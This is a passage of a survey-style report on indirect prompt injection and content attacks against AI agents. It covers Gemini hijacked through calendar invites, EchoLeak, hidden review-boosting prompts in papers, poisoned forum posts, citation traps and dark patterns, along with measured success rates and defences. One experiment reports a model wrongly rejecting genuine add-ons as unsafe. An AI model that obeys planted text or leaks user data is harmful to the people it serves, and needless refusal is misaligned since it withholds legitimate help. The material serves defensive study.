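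WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes how the researchers used calendar invitations with hidden instructions to turn off the lights, raise the shutters and switch on the boiler in a Tel Aviv flat. In other demonstrations, Gemini deleted a calendar event, read abuse aloud, started a video call that showed the user on camera, and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

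Google's design gave each service its own agent, and only a central planning model could start these agents. This should have prevented some of the damage, because the calendar agent couldn't operate the shutters. But the planner read what the calendar agent returned, including the planted title, and could then start the home-control agent. The damage therefore depended on all the permissions the assistant held, including many unrelated to calendars.

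The team tested the attacks only on their own accounts and filmed the results. The videos show that the attacks were possible, but the team did not report how often each one succeeded.

Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that they had carried out some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles, which don't depend on that setting. Nassi and colleagues also point out that a calendar may already accept invitations from people the victim knows. These could include a colleague or an estranged spouse with a motive to track the victim.

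### How the researchers rated the risk

The team adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, to rate 14 attacks. An attack's impact is its worst score for money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with 3 the easiest for the attacker. By the paper's definitions, most of the attacks score 3 for ordinary equipment, 2 for a computer-science graduate's skills, 3 for having no limits on timing, 2 for needing an email address, 3 for less than a day's preparation, and 2 for relying on something the user does often:

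likelihood = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". "Likely" here refers to how practical the attack is, not how often anyone tries it.

| Risk | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical | Filming the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Producing abusive content, switching on the boiler, switching lights on or off, locating the user |
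| Medium | Sending spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | Spreading disinformation |

The paper rates 73% of the threats high or above, but its table shows ten out of 14, which is 71%. The ratings also rest on uneven evidence. The paper describes a worm that would copy itself to the victim's contacts, but only as a possible extension of the email theft. It rates opening the windows as critical because someone might photograph the resident through them. It rates the safety impact, from the risk of a burglar climbing in, one level lower.

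The main result holds even if the attacks are somewhat harder than the team assumed. Lowering any one factor by one point reduces the likelihood score to 2.33, which counts as "likely", and the same ten attacks still rate high or above.

The estimate for a better-protected assistant is more fragile. Nassi and colleagues recommend several defences together, such as isolating the agents from one another and asking the user to confirm actions that follow from outside content. They expect an attacker to need months of work, expert skills and powerful computers to get past them:

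likelihood = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

That is just below 1.2, the upper limit for "unlikely", so no attack is rated above medium. One more point on any factor would return six attacks to high. The score for preparation time could rise by that point if an attacker needed only a few weeks.

### What Google changed, and what still got through

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a reply printed in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical" but said they had prompted a high-priority effort to speed up its defences. Wen told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the weaknesses and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

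Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five defences in addition to training the model itself:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out.
- Reminders placed around outside content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
- Software removes suspicious links and refuses to display images from outside addresses.
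- The assistant asks for confirmation before some risky actions.
- Notices tell users when Google has blocked an attack.

Google says the route EchoLeak used does not work against Gemini because of the rule on outside images. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so this defence works even when an attack has fooled the model.

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, soon got past the new defences by using notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, which Gemini's voice assistant reads out on request. The attack reached smart-home devices and could plant false information in the assistant's long-term memory. Yair's company, SafeBreach, told Google about the attack in August 2025, and Google fixed the problem in mid-November by improving its classifiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*.

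In January 2026 another company, Miggo, reported that an invitation could make Gemini copy details of a user's private meetings into a new calendar event that the attacker could read. The planted text resembled an ordinary user request, so a classifier had little to detect. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed and fixed this flaw too.

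Yair reported his bypass within about two months of Google saying its new protections were in place. That makes the assumption that an attacker would need many months of work look optimistic, at least for someone with his experience. The bypass doesn't directly refute the paper's lower risk rating, because Google had not adopted exactly the defences that the paper assumed.

According to The Hacker News (2026), SafeBreach lists no CVE number for the notification flaw, although the flaw closely resembles EchoLeak. A count of prompt injections based on the CVE register will therefore miss some that companies have confirmed and fixed.

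Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, published in April, that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of each one to retrain its defences. Simple rules can block a new attack while the slower retraining is under way. Google tests a new defence by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without it. Gavish says that attack success rates have fallen but gives no figures for them. The article's only percentage, 75%, is the increase in the production of synthetic attack data.

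### Documents written to sway a reader

The attacks on Copilot and Gemini made an assistant act against its user. Someone who writes a document may instead want to influence the user's decision about them, as the candidate with the doctored CV did.

PDF files can hide instructions because the text that software extracts can differ from what appears on the page. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an informal test in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, were given an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that only software could read. Both solved all six, even though Codex first wrote that it was treating embedded notes as content and not as instructions. Neither obeyed the stranger requests hidden in the file, including one to identify itself. Howard ran each assistant only once per version of the quiz, so the test gives no failure rate, but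 it suggests that an assistant can resist suspicious commands and still do extra work because of hidden text.

The best-documented cases come from *peer review*, in which conferences and journals ask researchers to judge one another's papers. Some reviewers give this task to an AI model. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* listed 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with hidden instructions for such a model. In ten papers, the instructions were to give a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline of what the review should praise.

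Eighteen papers is very few compared with the thousands that arXiv receives every month. But the count is a poor guide to how many conference submissions contained hidden instructions, because most authors who wanted to influence a conference would have no reason to post the doctored version publicly.

Some of the authors may have been setting a trap for reviewers who used AI. In November 2025 the Blog of the APA (2025), published by the American Philosophical Association, interviewed an author who had hidden a prompt in a paper. The interviewer asked whether the author had considered a prompt that wasn't self-serving, such as a request for a risotto recipe. The author hadn't thought of it at the time and would choose it in hindsight, but added that a reviewer who noticed such a prompt could easily work around it. That is a real difficulty for any trap, but a request for praise rewards the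 author whenever the reviewer fails to notice it, and a favourable review doesn't by itself reveal that a machine wrote it.

Experiments confirm that hidden requests can work. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that one fixed instruction raised the scores that AI reviewers gave. An instruction refined by repeated testing on a stand-in reviewer raised them more reliably. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of such experiments, reports that hidden instructions also reduced the number of weaknesses that AI reviewers mentioned. Susceptibility varied widely between models, and some were highly vulnerable.

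The overview also cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised the scores AI reviewers gave them by an average of 0.45 points. A conference that strips out hidden text therefore removes only one way of influencing an AI reviewer.

### When the organisers hide the text

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbids authors to hide instructions in their papers and can reject all of an offender's submissions. According to the Blog of the APA, however, ICML considers hidden text acceptable if it is intended to detect reviewers' use of AI. The blog describes hidden text that asks the model to include an inconspicuous mark in the review, such as an invented citation. The reviewer is unlikely to notice the mark, but whoever planted the request knows to look for it.

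ICML hid its own prompts in every paper submitted to its 2026 conference, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Nihar Shah, the scientific integrity chair, led the team that did this, and he says it identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI when they weren't supposed to.

ICML could penalise reviewers who broke its rules on AI because its reviewers often submit papers too. Authors must nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and ICML had warned that reviewers who neglected their duties could have their own submissions rejected. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of these nominated reviewers had broken the rules. This also penalised their co-authors, who may have known nothing about the violations.

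The trap is itself an indirect prompt injection, so it catches only reviewers whose AI model follows the hidden text:

reviewers caught ≈ reviewers who gave the paper to a model × share of models that followed the text

If half the models had ignored the text, for example, the 398 reviewers caught would imply that about 800 broke the rules. The share of models that follow such text is unknown, and it will probably fall as developers train models to resist planted instructions. The training that protects Copilot and Gemini users would therefore also let more of these reviewers go undetected.

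Organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid prompts in papers. A researcher named Atito, who found one in the organisers' version of her paper, told The Transmitter that the method was a "poor mechanism". She thinks it may filter out some bad reviews but doesn't address the larger problems of peer review, and that organisers blame reviewers too much because they are the visible point of failure. Shah calls hidden prompts "viable and feasible". The ICML results support his view on detection, but Atito's objection still applies because a paper whose reviewer is caught relying on AI still needs a careful review.

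### Who bears the harm

The person using the assistant is not always the one who suffers when it goes wrong.

| Case | Who uses the assistant | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An employee | The employer, and people whose details are in its files |
| Calendar invitations | The owner of the account | The owner, and others in the home |
| Hidden requests for praise | A reviewer | The conference, and authors of competing papers |
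| Organisers' hidden prompts | A reviewer | The reviewer, and any co-authors |

This affects which defences can work. Asking the user to confirm before the shutters open is useful because the user doesn't want a burglar in the flat. A reviewer who has handed a paper to a model has much less reason to question a glowing review, and loses little by submitting it. Microsoft and Google were also protecting their own customers, whereas a company whose model misjudges competing papers has no such reason to protect the researchers who wrote them. The conferences had to protect those researchers with rules and penalties.

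Courts could face a similar problem. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that white-on-white text has turned up in a US court filing. The article appeared in a trade publication for search marketers, which is weak evidence for a legal event, so this report treats the case as unconfirmed. If one side did sway an AI tool that a judge or clerk relied on, it would harm the other side, which has no control over the tool. But the other side would normally receive a copy of the filing and could search it for hidden text, whereas researchers usually can't check competing papers before a conference makes its decision.

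## False information that contains no instructions

A court filing can mislead an AI tool without hidden text, simply by stating something false. A tool that believes the statement will reason correctly from a false premise. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference between instructions and false information with two websites that sell airline tickets. One instructs visiting agents to ignore cheaper competitors. The other promises to refund 90% of the fare after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket should buy from the second site if the promise is true, but the same choice loses the user's money if the promise is false.

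A filter that looks for commands misses such a promise, and filters that look for unnatural text do no better. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three filters of the second kind on web text with planted additions in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. The altered text read more fluently than the genuine text, so the filters would have tended to discard the genuine text.

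Some models that reject hidden commands still accept hidden falsehoods, as GPT-5.6-luna did in the simulated home. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by hiding them in the same parts of web pages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product in 2.3% of cases when the pages contained commands and 18.2% when they contained false evidence. Most of the 13 models resisted both, and the average rates were 0.3% for commands and 2.4% for false evidence.

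### Poisoned collections and popular threads

Early experiments on false content targeted the document collections that assistants search before answering. The PoisonedRAG attack showed that a few false passages in a collection could make a system give the attacker's chosen answer to a particular question. Zhang and colleagues point out that such experiments usually assume the attacker can add documents, which is often unrealistic for a company's private files. Anyone can publish on the open web, but the attacker then needs a search engine to return the page.

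Zhang's team found a way around that obstacle in deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. On topics such as restaurants and antivirus software, these agents kept returning to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that the public can edit. The team simulated a short addition to one such page, without posting anything, and counted how often the report mentioned the product or business it promoted:

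P(mention) = P(page returned) × P(mention, given that the page was returned)

For an agent called STORM, this was about 37% (76.2% × 48.6%). The other two agents tested mentioned it in 31% and 22% of reports. The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% covers only runs where the search returned the altered text.

After publicity about an early draft, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks. The researchers then simulated one on 460 questions about supplements, and a nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

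### Ten passages, some of them false

Zhan and colleagues measured how the amount of false material affects an agent's judgement. They tested five agents built on models from 2024, in more than 11,000 runs across two attacks. In the first attack, each agent searched for evidence on a claim and judged whether the claim was true. The search returned ten passages, and the team had made one, three or five of them false. They measured the *drift rate*, which is the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding runs in which the agent declined to decide.

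Without an attack, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. This rose to 40.2% when one passage in ten was false, 55.8% when three were and 57.9% when five were. Most of the increase came from the first false passage, and going from three to five added little.

Neutral wording in the style of a news agency misled the agents most, with a drift rate of 54.8%. The rate was 42.4% for formal academic wording and 36.9% for gossipy wording. Zhan and colleagues suspect that training has made models more resistant to text written to persuade.

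A prestigious source can still make agents more likely to accept false claims. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave deep-research agents false documents in several formats. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when it came in a research paper and in 37.5% when it came in a social media post. Attributing the papers to obscure institutions instead of prestigious ones lowered the rate for papers to 46.2%. The two studies may not conflict, since Zhan's team varied the tone of short passages, while Zhu's varied the type of document and its apparent source.

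Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident (14.5% against 6.8%). These percentages correspond to only about ten errors and five, so this finding needs a larger test.

### A trap made of citations

The second attack wastes an agent's effort. Zhan's team took a network of 9,878 real academic papers and added fake ones that cited each other in circles. They then asked the agents to write literature reviews. An agent that opened a fake survey and followed its references found more fakes, and could end up back where it started.

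The agents entered the trap in 59.1% of runs and then spent just over half of their lookups on fake papers. The waste was small, at about two lookups per trapped run. The agents circled repeatedly in only 0.9% of runs. In 27.0%, the agent accepted the fake papers without circling, which may do more harm if those papers end up in the review.

| Agent | Wrong verdicts when half the passages were false | Runs that entered the citation trap |
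|---|---|---|
| *Models from 2024* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| *Newer models* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama 3's low trap rate is misleading because the model looked up a paper and followed its references in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8.

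Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to one attack does not predict resistance to the other. They argue this is because false passages exploit how an agent judges text, while the trap exploits how readily it follows links. They trained a statistical model to predict when one attack would succeed, then tested it on the other attack, and did this in both directions. The scores were 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

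The agents' own results are less clear-cut, but a good result on one test seems to be weak evidence of a good result on the other. Among the 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on false passages and, excluding Llama 3, on the trap, while Qwen2.5 did worst on both. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest wrong verdicts of any model and still entered 58% of the traps.

Newer models judged false passages better, with an average drift rate of 42.5%, down from 58.4%. Their average trap rate was 72.7%, the same as for the four 2024 models other than Llama 3, but once trapped they wasted a smaller share of their lookups.

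Results for current models also depend heavily on the task. In the product tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the attacker's choice in none of 264 attacks, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. At most three of the ten search results were false in those tests, and an agent could avoid risk by recommending a well-known brand.

### Interfaces designed to mislead people

*Dark patterns* are interface designs meant to steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping or an invented count of other shoppers. Some contain no false statement. The attacker in this case is the owner of the site, and companies were misleading human users this way long before agents arrived.

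*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) tested agents on 700 web tasks with dark patterns, 600 on generated sites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. An agent could avoid every dark pattern and still complete the user's task. A dark pattern counted as effective if the agent triggered it, even if the agent also completed the task.

The dark patterns worked on the six agents in 60% to 79% of attempts on the generated sites and 55% to 71% on the real ones. For human participants, who had no warning, the rates were 31% and 33%. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed almost every task on the generated sites, so the sites themselves were not too hard. The most effective type against agents was obstruction, such as demanding unnecessary personal details before letting a user close an account.

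Larger models did worse, and so did a model that was allowed to reason for longer. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL rose from about 40% for the smallest version to 73.7% for the largest, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from about 38% to 71.2% when it could reason for longer. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing when it had little time to reason. When it had more time, it closed the pop-up but later decided that the promotion might be a sign of quality, and bought that air fryer.

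Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. Part of the effect may arise because weaker models, like Llama 3 in the citation test, avoid some traps by getting little done. The smallest Qwen model, for example, completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and in at least 44% of attempts it neither finished nor triggered the trick. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5 was slightly less vulnerable than the older GPT-4o, and extra reasoning made little difference to OpenAI's o3.

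Warnings helped somewhat. Across four agents, task success averaged 23.4% without a defence, 42.6% when the agent's instructions described dark patterns, and 58.3% when a second model pointed out those patterns on the page.

### Limiting what each field may claim

A person reading a restaurant app knows that the restaurant wrote its own description and that the platform calculated the rating. An agent may receive both as text that doesn't show which came from whom. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes an agent told to order from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant has a rating of 3.9 and a competitor has 4.5, but the attacker claims a platform rating of 4.9 in the tags that describe its food. An agent that believes the claim orders from the attacker, and the order appears to match the request if a safeguard reviews only the agent's actions.

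PIPES checks a tool's response before the agent reads it. A separate language model asks two questions about each part:

- Is this the kind of information that belongs here? Tags may describe food but may not set ratings.
- Does it contradict a more trusted source? The platform's own rating outranks anything the restaurant writes.

Emails and web pages have no such fixed fields, so PIPES checks them against the agent's reason for opening them. If the agent is looking in an inbox for a login code from GitHub, PIPES checks that the content is a code and that GitHub sent it. In the experiments, the software deleted any part that failed either check.

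The researchers built 195 attack scenarios and gave an automated attacker up to ten attempts at each. The attacker could see the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. PIPES reduced the attacker's average success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% against Google's Gemma 4 and from 21.6% to 1.1% against GPT-5.6 Luna. A safeguard that reviewed actions left the rate against Gemma at about 21%. Average performance on ordinary tasks did not fall.

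PIPES checks whether a source is entitled to make a claim, but it cannot check whether the claim is true. A false value passes if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict more trusted information. The forged kettle reviews from the start of this report would probably pass, because reviewers are supposed to say whether a kettle is reliable. The attacker in these tests controlled only one part of one response, so the results don't cover several false sources that support each other.

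### The cost of doubt

An agent that ignored its sources would go back to inventing answers and would miss anything that happened after its training. Even partial distrust can make an agent less useful. Zhan and colleagues tried filtering out unusual text and telling agents to scrutinise what their tools returned. These defences stopped the citation traps and cut the success rate of false passages from 41% to between 14% and 22%, but the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 83% to between 48% and 58%.

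Chen's team asked models that had resisted their product attacks for help choosing add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Two of the models failed in opposite ways. With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but it recommended a fictitious add-on every time the researchers planted one. Claude rejected it every time.

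Blocking public forums is a cruder defense than having an agent doubt what it reads there. When Zhang's team blocked them for one research agent, its average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The team warns that such scores may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience, which is often why people consult a forum.

Schlichtkrull proposes concentrating checks where a mistake would do serious harm, as human fact-checkers do. In his tests, Claude Sonnet 4 relayed 61.7% of misleading documents with no protection, 15.0% with a fact-check and 1.7% with a warning about the source. These rates cover only misleading documents, so they don't show how often a warning would make the model discard a true one.

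### When a second source helps

Checking a claim against a second source works when the sources' errors are independent. If one source in ten on a topic is false, two independent sources will both be false only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if whoever writes a false source always supplies a matching second one, both will be false 10% of the time, and the agent will become more confident without good reason.

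In one of Chen's experiments, one fake source persuaded Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time, two different ones 55% and three 77%. Three copies of the same source worked no better than one. The model evidently gave weight to agreement between sources, but not to whether they were independent.

Other agents barely looked for confirmation. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built a small artificial internet about invented events, so that models could not answer from memory. Placing one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, although true articles were still available and it could search without limit. It averaged 6.6 tool calls per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article. In a small sample of people using the same search tool, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%.

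Checking a report afterwards is less useful if the checker searches the same contaminated material. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify finished reports this way. The share of reports with the false conclusion fell from between 60% and 76% to between 20% and 58%, depending on the model. For one model, combining this check with a warning at the start worked slightly worse than either defence alone, perhaps because the checker found the false document again and accepted it.

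Agents are much better at detecting false information when they have genuine material to compare it with. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) planted altered datasets where AI research agents would find them. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported the false finding without any caveat in 49.6% of runs and flagged the manipulation in 6%. Some questioned the genuine dataset instead. When the researchers had the agents audit each dataset's origin and contents, the agents never reported the false finding without a caveat. Inconsistency with related datasets was one of the best warning signs. The agents could check for it because the researchers planted only one false dataset at a time and left the related ones intact.

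An agent therefore needs to consider who could have written the second source. Researchers don't always agree on this. Chen's team assumes that an attacker cannot control Wikipedia, while Zhang's team counts it among the pages that anyone can edit.

A trustworthy source can also mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents documents that were entirely true but answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.3. Fact-checking the documents would not have prevented this.

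## How the cases compare with each other and with breaking into the system

Altered signs, hidden text and false sources all leave an agent's own software untouched. In July 2015, by contrast, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee's systems over the mobile network while a WIRED reporter was driving it. The Jeep was not an AI agent, but the attack is a good example of direct compromise to compare them with because public records cover the access, the effects and the repair in unusual detail.

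### The Jeep takeover

Fortune (2015) reported that the researchers were miles away from the Jeep, which was on a highway. They cut its transmission and later its brakes, and it ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. According to *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint notice by the FBI and NHTSA, they could operate the door locks, turn signals, radio and GPS at any speed, but could shut down the engine, disable the brakes or steer only when the car was moving at about 5 to 10 mph.

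Miller and Valasek's paper, published by IOActive (2015), the security firm where Valasek worked, describes the attack as the culmination of three years of research into car security. The attack required no contact with the victim's car, which could be anywhere in the United States. But in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American company, lists physical access to a vehicle among the requirements, along with extensive technical knowledge and a long time to write the code. The accounts are consistent if FCA US meant the requirements for developing the attack, because the researchers needed a Jeep to study, though not necessarily the victim's.

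The company had known of a potential flaw since January 2014, when an outside tester found a communications port that should not have been open. According to the chronology that FCA US (2015) gave NHTSA, it began improving new cars in July 2014 but did not release a software update for older ones until 16 July 2015. A week later the carrier, Sprint, closed the long-range route on its own network, which required no action from owners.

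FCA US also recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for the update at NHTSA's request, but maintained that the flaw was not legally a defect. The update spread much more slowly than the network block. It had reached 38% of the vehicles by October 2015 and 68% by January 2016, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). Two years after the recall began, it had reached 98.6%, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

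### The cases side by side

In the table, "product" means researchers misled or broke into something customers could already use, and "field" means somebody used the method outside research. "Laboratory" covers researchers' own vehicles and models.

| Case | What the attacker altered | Weakness used | Strongest evidence | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep takeover | Software and commands inside the car | Open communications port | Product | Software update, network block, recall |
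| Stickers hiding a stop sign | The sign's surface | Detector misreads unusual patterns | Product: one car model of four | Agreement with the researchers to keep brands anonymous |
| Tape on a speed-limit sign | One digit | Camera misreads the digit | Product: 2016 Teslas | No fix for that hardware |
| Pictures that pass for signs | Roadside pictures | Detector accepts a non-sign, and the car remembers it | Product: two cars | Not reported |
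| Phantom images | Light on a road, or half a second of an advertisement | No check that an object is real | Product | Mobileye: no flaw. Tesla: drivers must pay attention |
| False lane | Small stickers on the road | Tolerance for worn paint | Product: one Tesla | "Not a real-world concern" |
| Printed commands | A sign in the camera's view | Model trusts text it reads | Laboratory | None, as these were research systems |
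| Fake software library | A website | No firm boundary between data and instructions | Field, with no confirmed victims | Not reported |
| EchoLeak | An email | The same missing boundary, plus automatic loading of outside content | Product | Fix on Microsoft's servers |
| Calendar invitations | An invitation's title | The same missing boundary, plus wide permissions | Product | Filters, confirmations, link removal |
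| ICML's hidden text | Papers under review | The same missing boundary | Field: hundreds of reviewers identified | Not reported |
| False additions to public pages | A forum thread | Agent relies on a few editable sources | Simulated edits | Not reported |

The hidden text that ICML itself planted is the only case with a confirmed effect on people outside a test. The number of victims doesn't explain how the makers responded. FCA US and Microsoft both repaired their products, although neither knew of a real incident. Tesla and Mobileye also faced demonstrations without victims, but they mostly declined to act.

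NHTSA called the Jeep flaw an unreasonable risk because an intruder could control critical systems, a huge number of vehicles had the flaw, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work. The lane stickers also affected steering, but they worked at one intersection on one car, with a driver who was supposed to be watching.

### Cheap to place, harder to find

Placing the change in an environmental attack is often cheap and easy, since tape costs very little and an email costs almost nothing. But published success rates are a poor guide to how hard or expensive it is to find a change that works on a commercial system the attacker can't inspect.

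In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang's team tried three methods on four cars. One method had fooled unfamiliar academic models 89.8% of the time but failed on all four cars. Eykholt's stickers had worked only 18.9% of the time in comparable tests, yet one version hid a stop sign from one of the cars in every run. None of the methods had publicly released code, so Wang's team had to rebuild all three. Testing 14 signs three times each then took over two hours per car. This took far less effort than the Jeep research, but the team had no assurance that any of the signs would work.

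Evidence from driving models is mixed too. *UniAda* (2026) found that three techniques for misleading one driving model had only weak effects on another. *Beyond Crash* (2026) found that patches designed against one version of a model still worked on other versions, possibly because the versions shared the same type of image-processing network. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a routine software update will stop an existing patch.

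Attackers who use text have an easier time because they can often subscribe to the same model as their victims and test wording on it, but most don't seem to do this. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions planted on websites simply tried to override the agent's task, and one stock template appeared on 1,018 hosts. Researchers who work on adversarial patterns have noticed a similar gap between what attackers could do and what they do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that "Real attackers don't compute gradients", the calculations used to refine such patterns.

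This may be changing for text. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes phishing emails, reported by the security company Barracuda in October, that were designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Someone who bought a ready-made tool would not have to find an attack themselves, which is the step that takes the most work.

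A simple formula separates the two costs. If an attack costs D to develop and c to use each time, and succeeds with probability p, then over m attempts

average cost per success = D / (m × p) + c / p

Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in takes 1,000 hours to develop and almost no time to use, and always works. Over 1,000 attempts, it takes about one hour of work per success. Suppose also that a projected image takes ten hours to design and an hour to set up each time, and works one time in twenty. Over 1,000 attempts, it takes about 20 hours per success. But someone who wants to harm one person once would expect to spend about 30 hours on the projection and 1,000 on the break-in. It is therefore fair to say that many environmental attacks take little effort against a single target, but doubtful that this holds for attacks on a whole fleet.

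### Reliability and reach

An intruder's command doesn't depend on how a model interprets a scene. Once Miller and Valasek's attack worked, the main limits on what they could do were the car's speed and the functions they had learned to control. By contrast, success rates for environmental attacks range from zero to nearly 100%, and they can change when the maker replaces the model.

Those rates also measure different things. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that some studies of attacks on vehicle sensors count any wrong label as a success, while others count getting past a popular defence. Few establish whether the vehicle then does anything dangerous, so ranking the cases by their headline percentages would be a mistake. For example, the 97% for pictures that pass for signs refers to icons on a dashboard, while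 the attack on the Jeep disabled its brakes.

How widely an attack reaches depends more on the medium than on whether the attacker broke in. The Jeep flaw exposed hundreds of thousands of cars across the country. A sticker affects only susceptible cars that pass it, although it keeps working until somebody removes it. An attack through text can reach as widely as a break-in. A website's operator can add an instruction to many pages with one change to the server. A weakness in a hosted assistant, such as EchoLeak, is present in every customer's account until the company fixes it, so its reach is closer to that of the Jeep flaw than to that of a taped sign.

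### Traces, detection and attribution

Physical attacks vary in how much evidence they leave. A sticker stays on the sign, where an investigator can photograph it. A projected figure disappears when the projector is turned off, and a half-second segment of an advertisement leaves nothing on the road. Digital attacks vary just as much. In EchoLeak, the planted email told Copilot not to reveal its source, and Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

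The victim's own records may not show the attack. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, an email led the agent to send private inbox data to an outside address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the logs of the victim's browser or employer, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

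Break-ins can be hard to prove as well. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) covers 30 reports from owners who suspected that hackers had interfered with or stolen from their cars. Owners made 26 of them after WIRED's article appeared, and most were about systems such as the radio or air conditioning. NHTSA confirmed none of the reports. An owner whose car braked for a phantom would have the same difficulty, since a sudden stop looks much like an ordinary malfunction. Andy Weedman needed several drives to connect his Tesla's braking with a billboard, even though the billboard stayed in one place.

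The two routes differ most in how they can be detected. A maker can look for an intruder by checking whether the software still matches the original. This check finds nothing after environmental manipulation, because nobody has changed the software. A defender has to judge the content instead, and quickly enough for the answer to be useful. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a protection relay in an electricity grid may work on a cycle of four milliseconds, while one method of authenticating a recording needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. They argue that detectors alone should not make the decisions in safety-critical systems.

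### What a repair consists of

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak about two months after researchers reported it. But some security researchers conclude that environmental attacks can't be patched. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre comes close to this view for language models, and The Record quotes him calling prompt injection a "residual risk".

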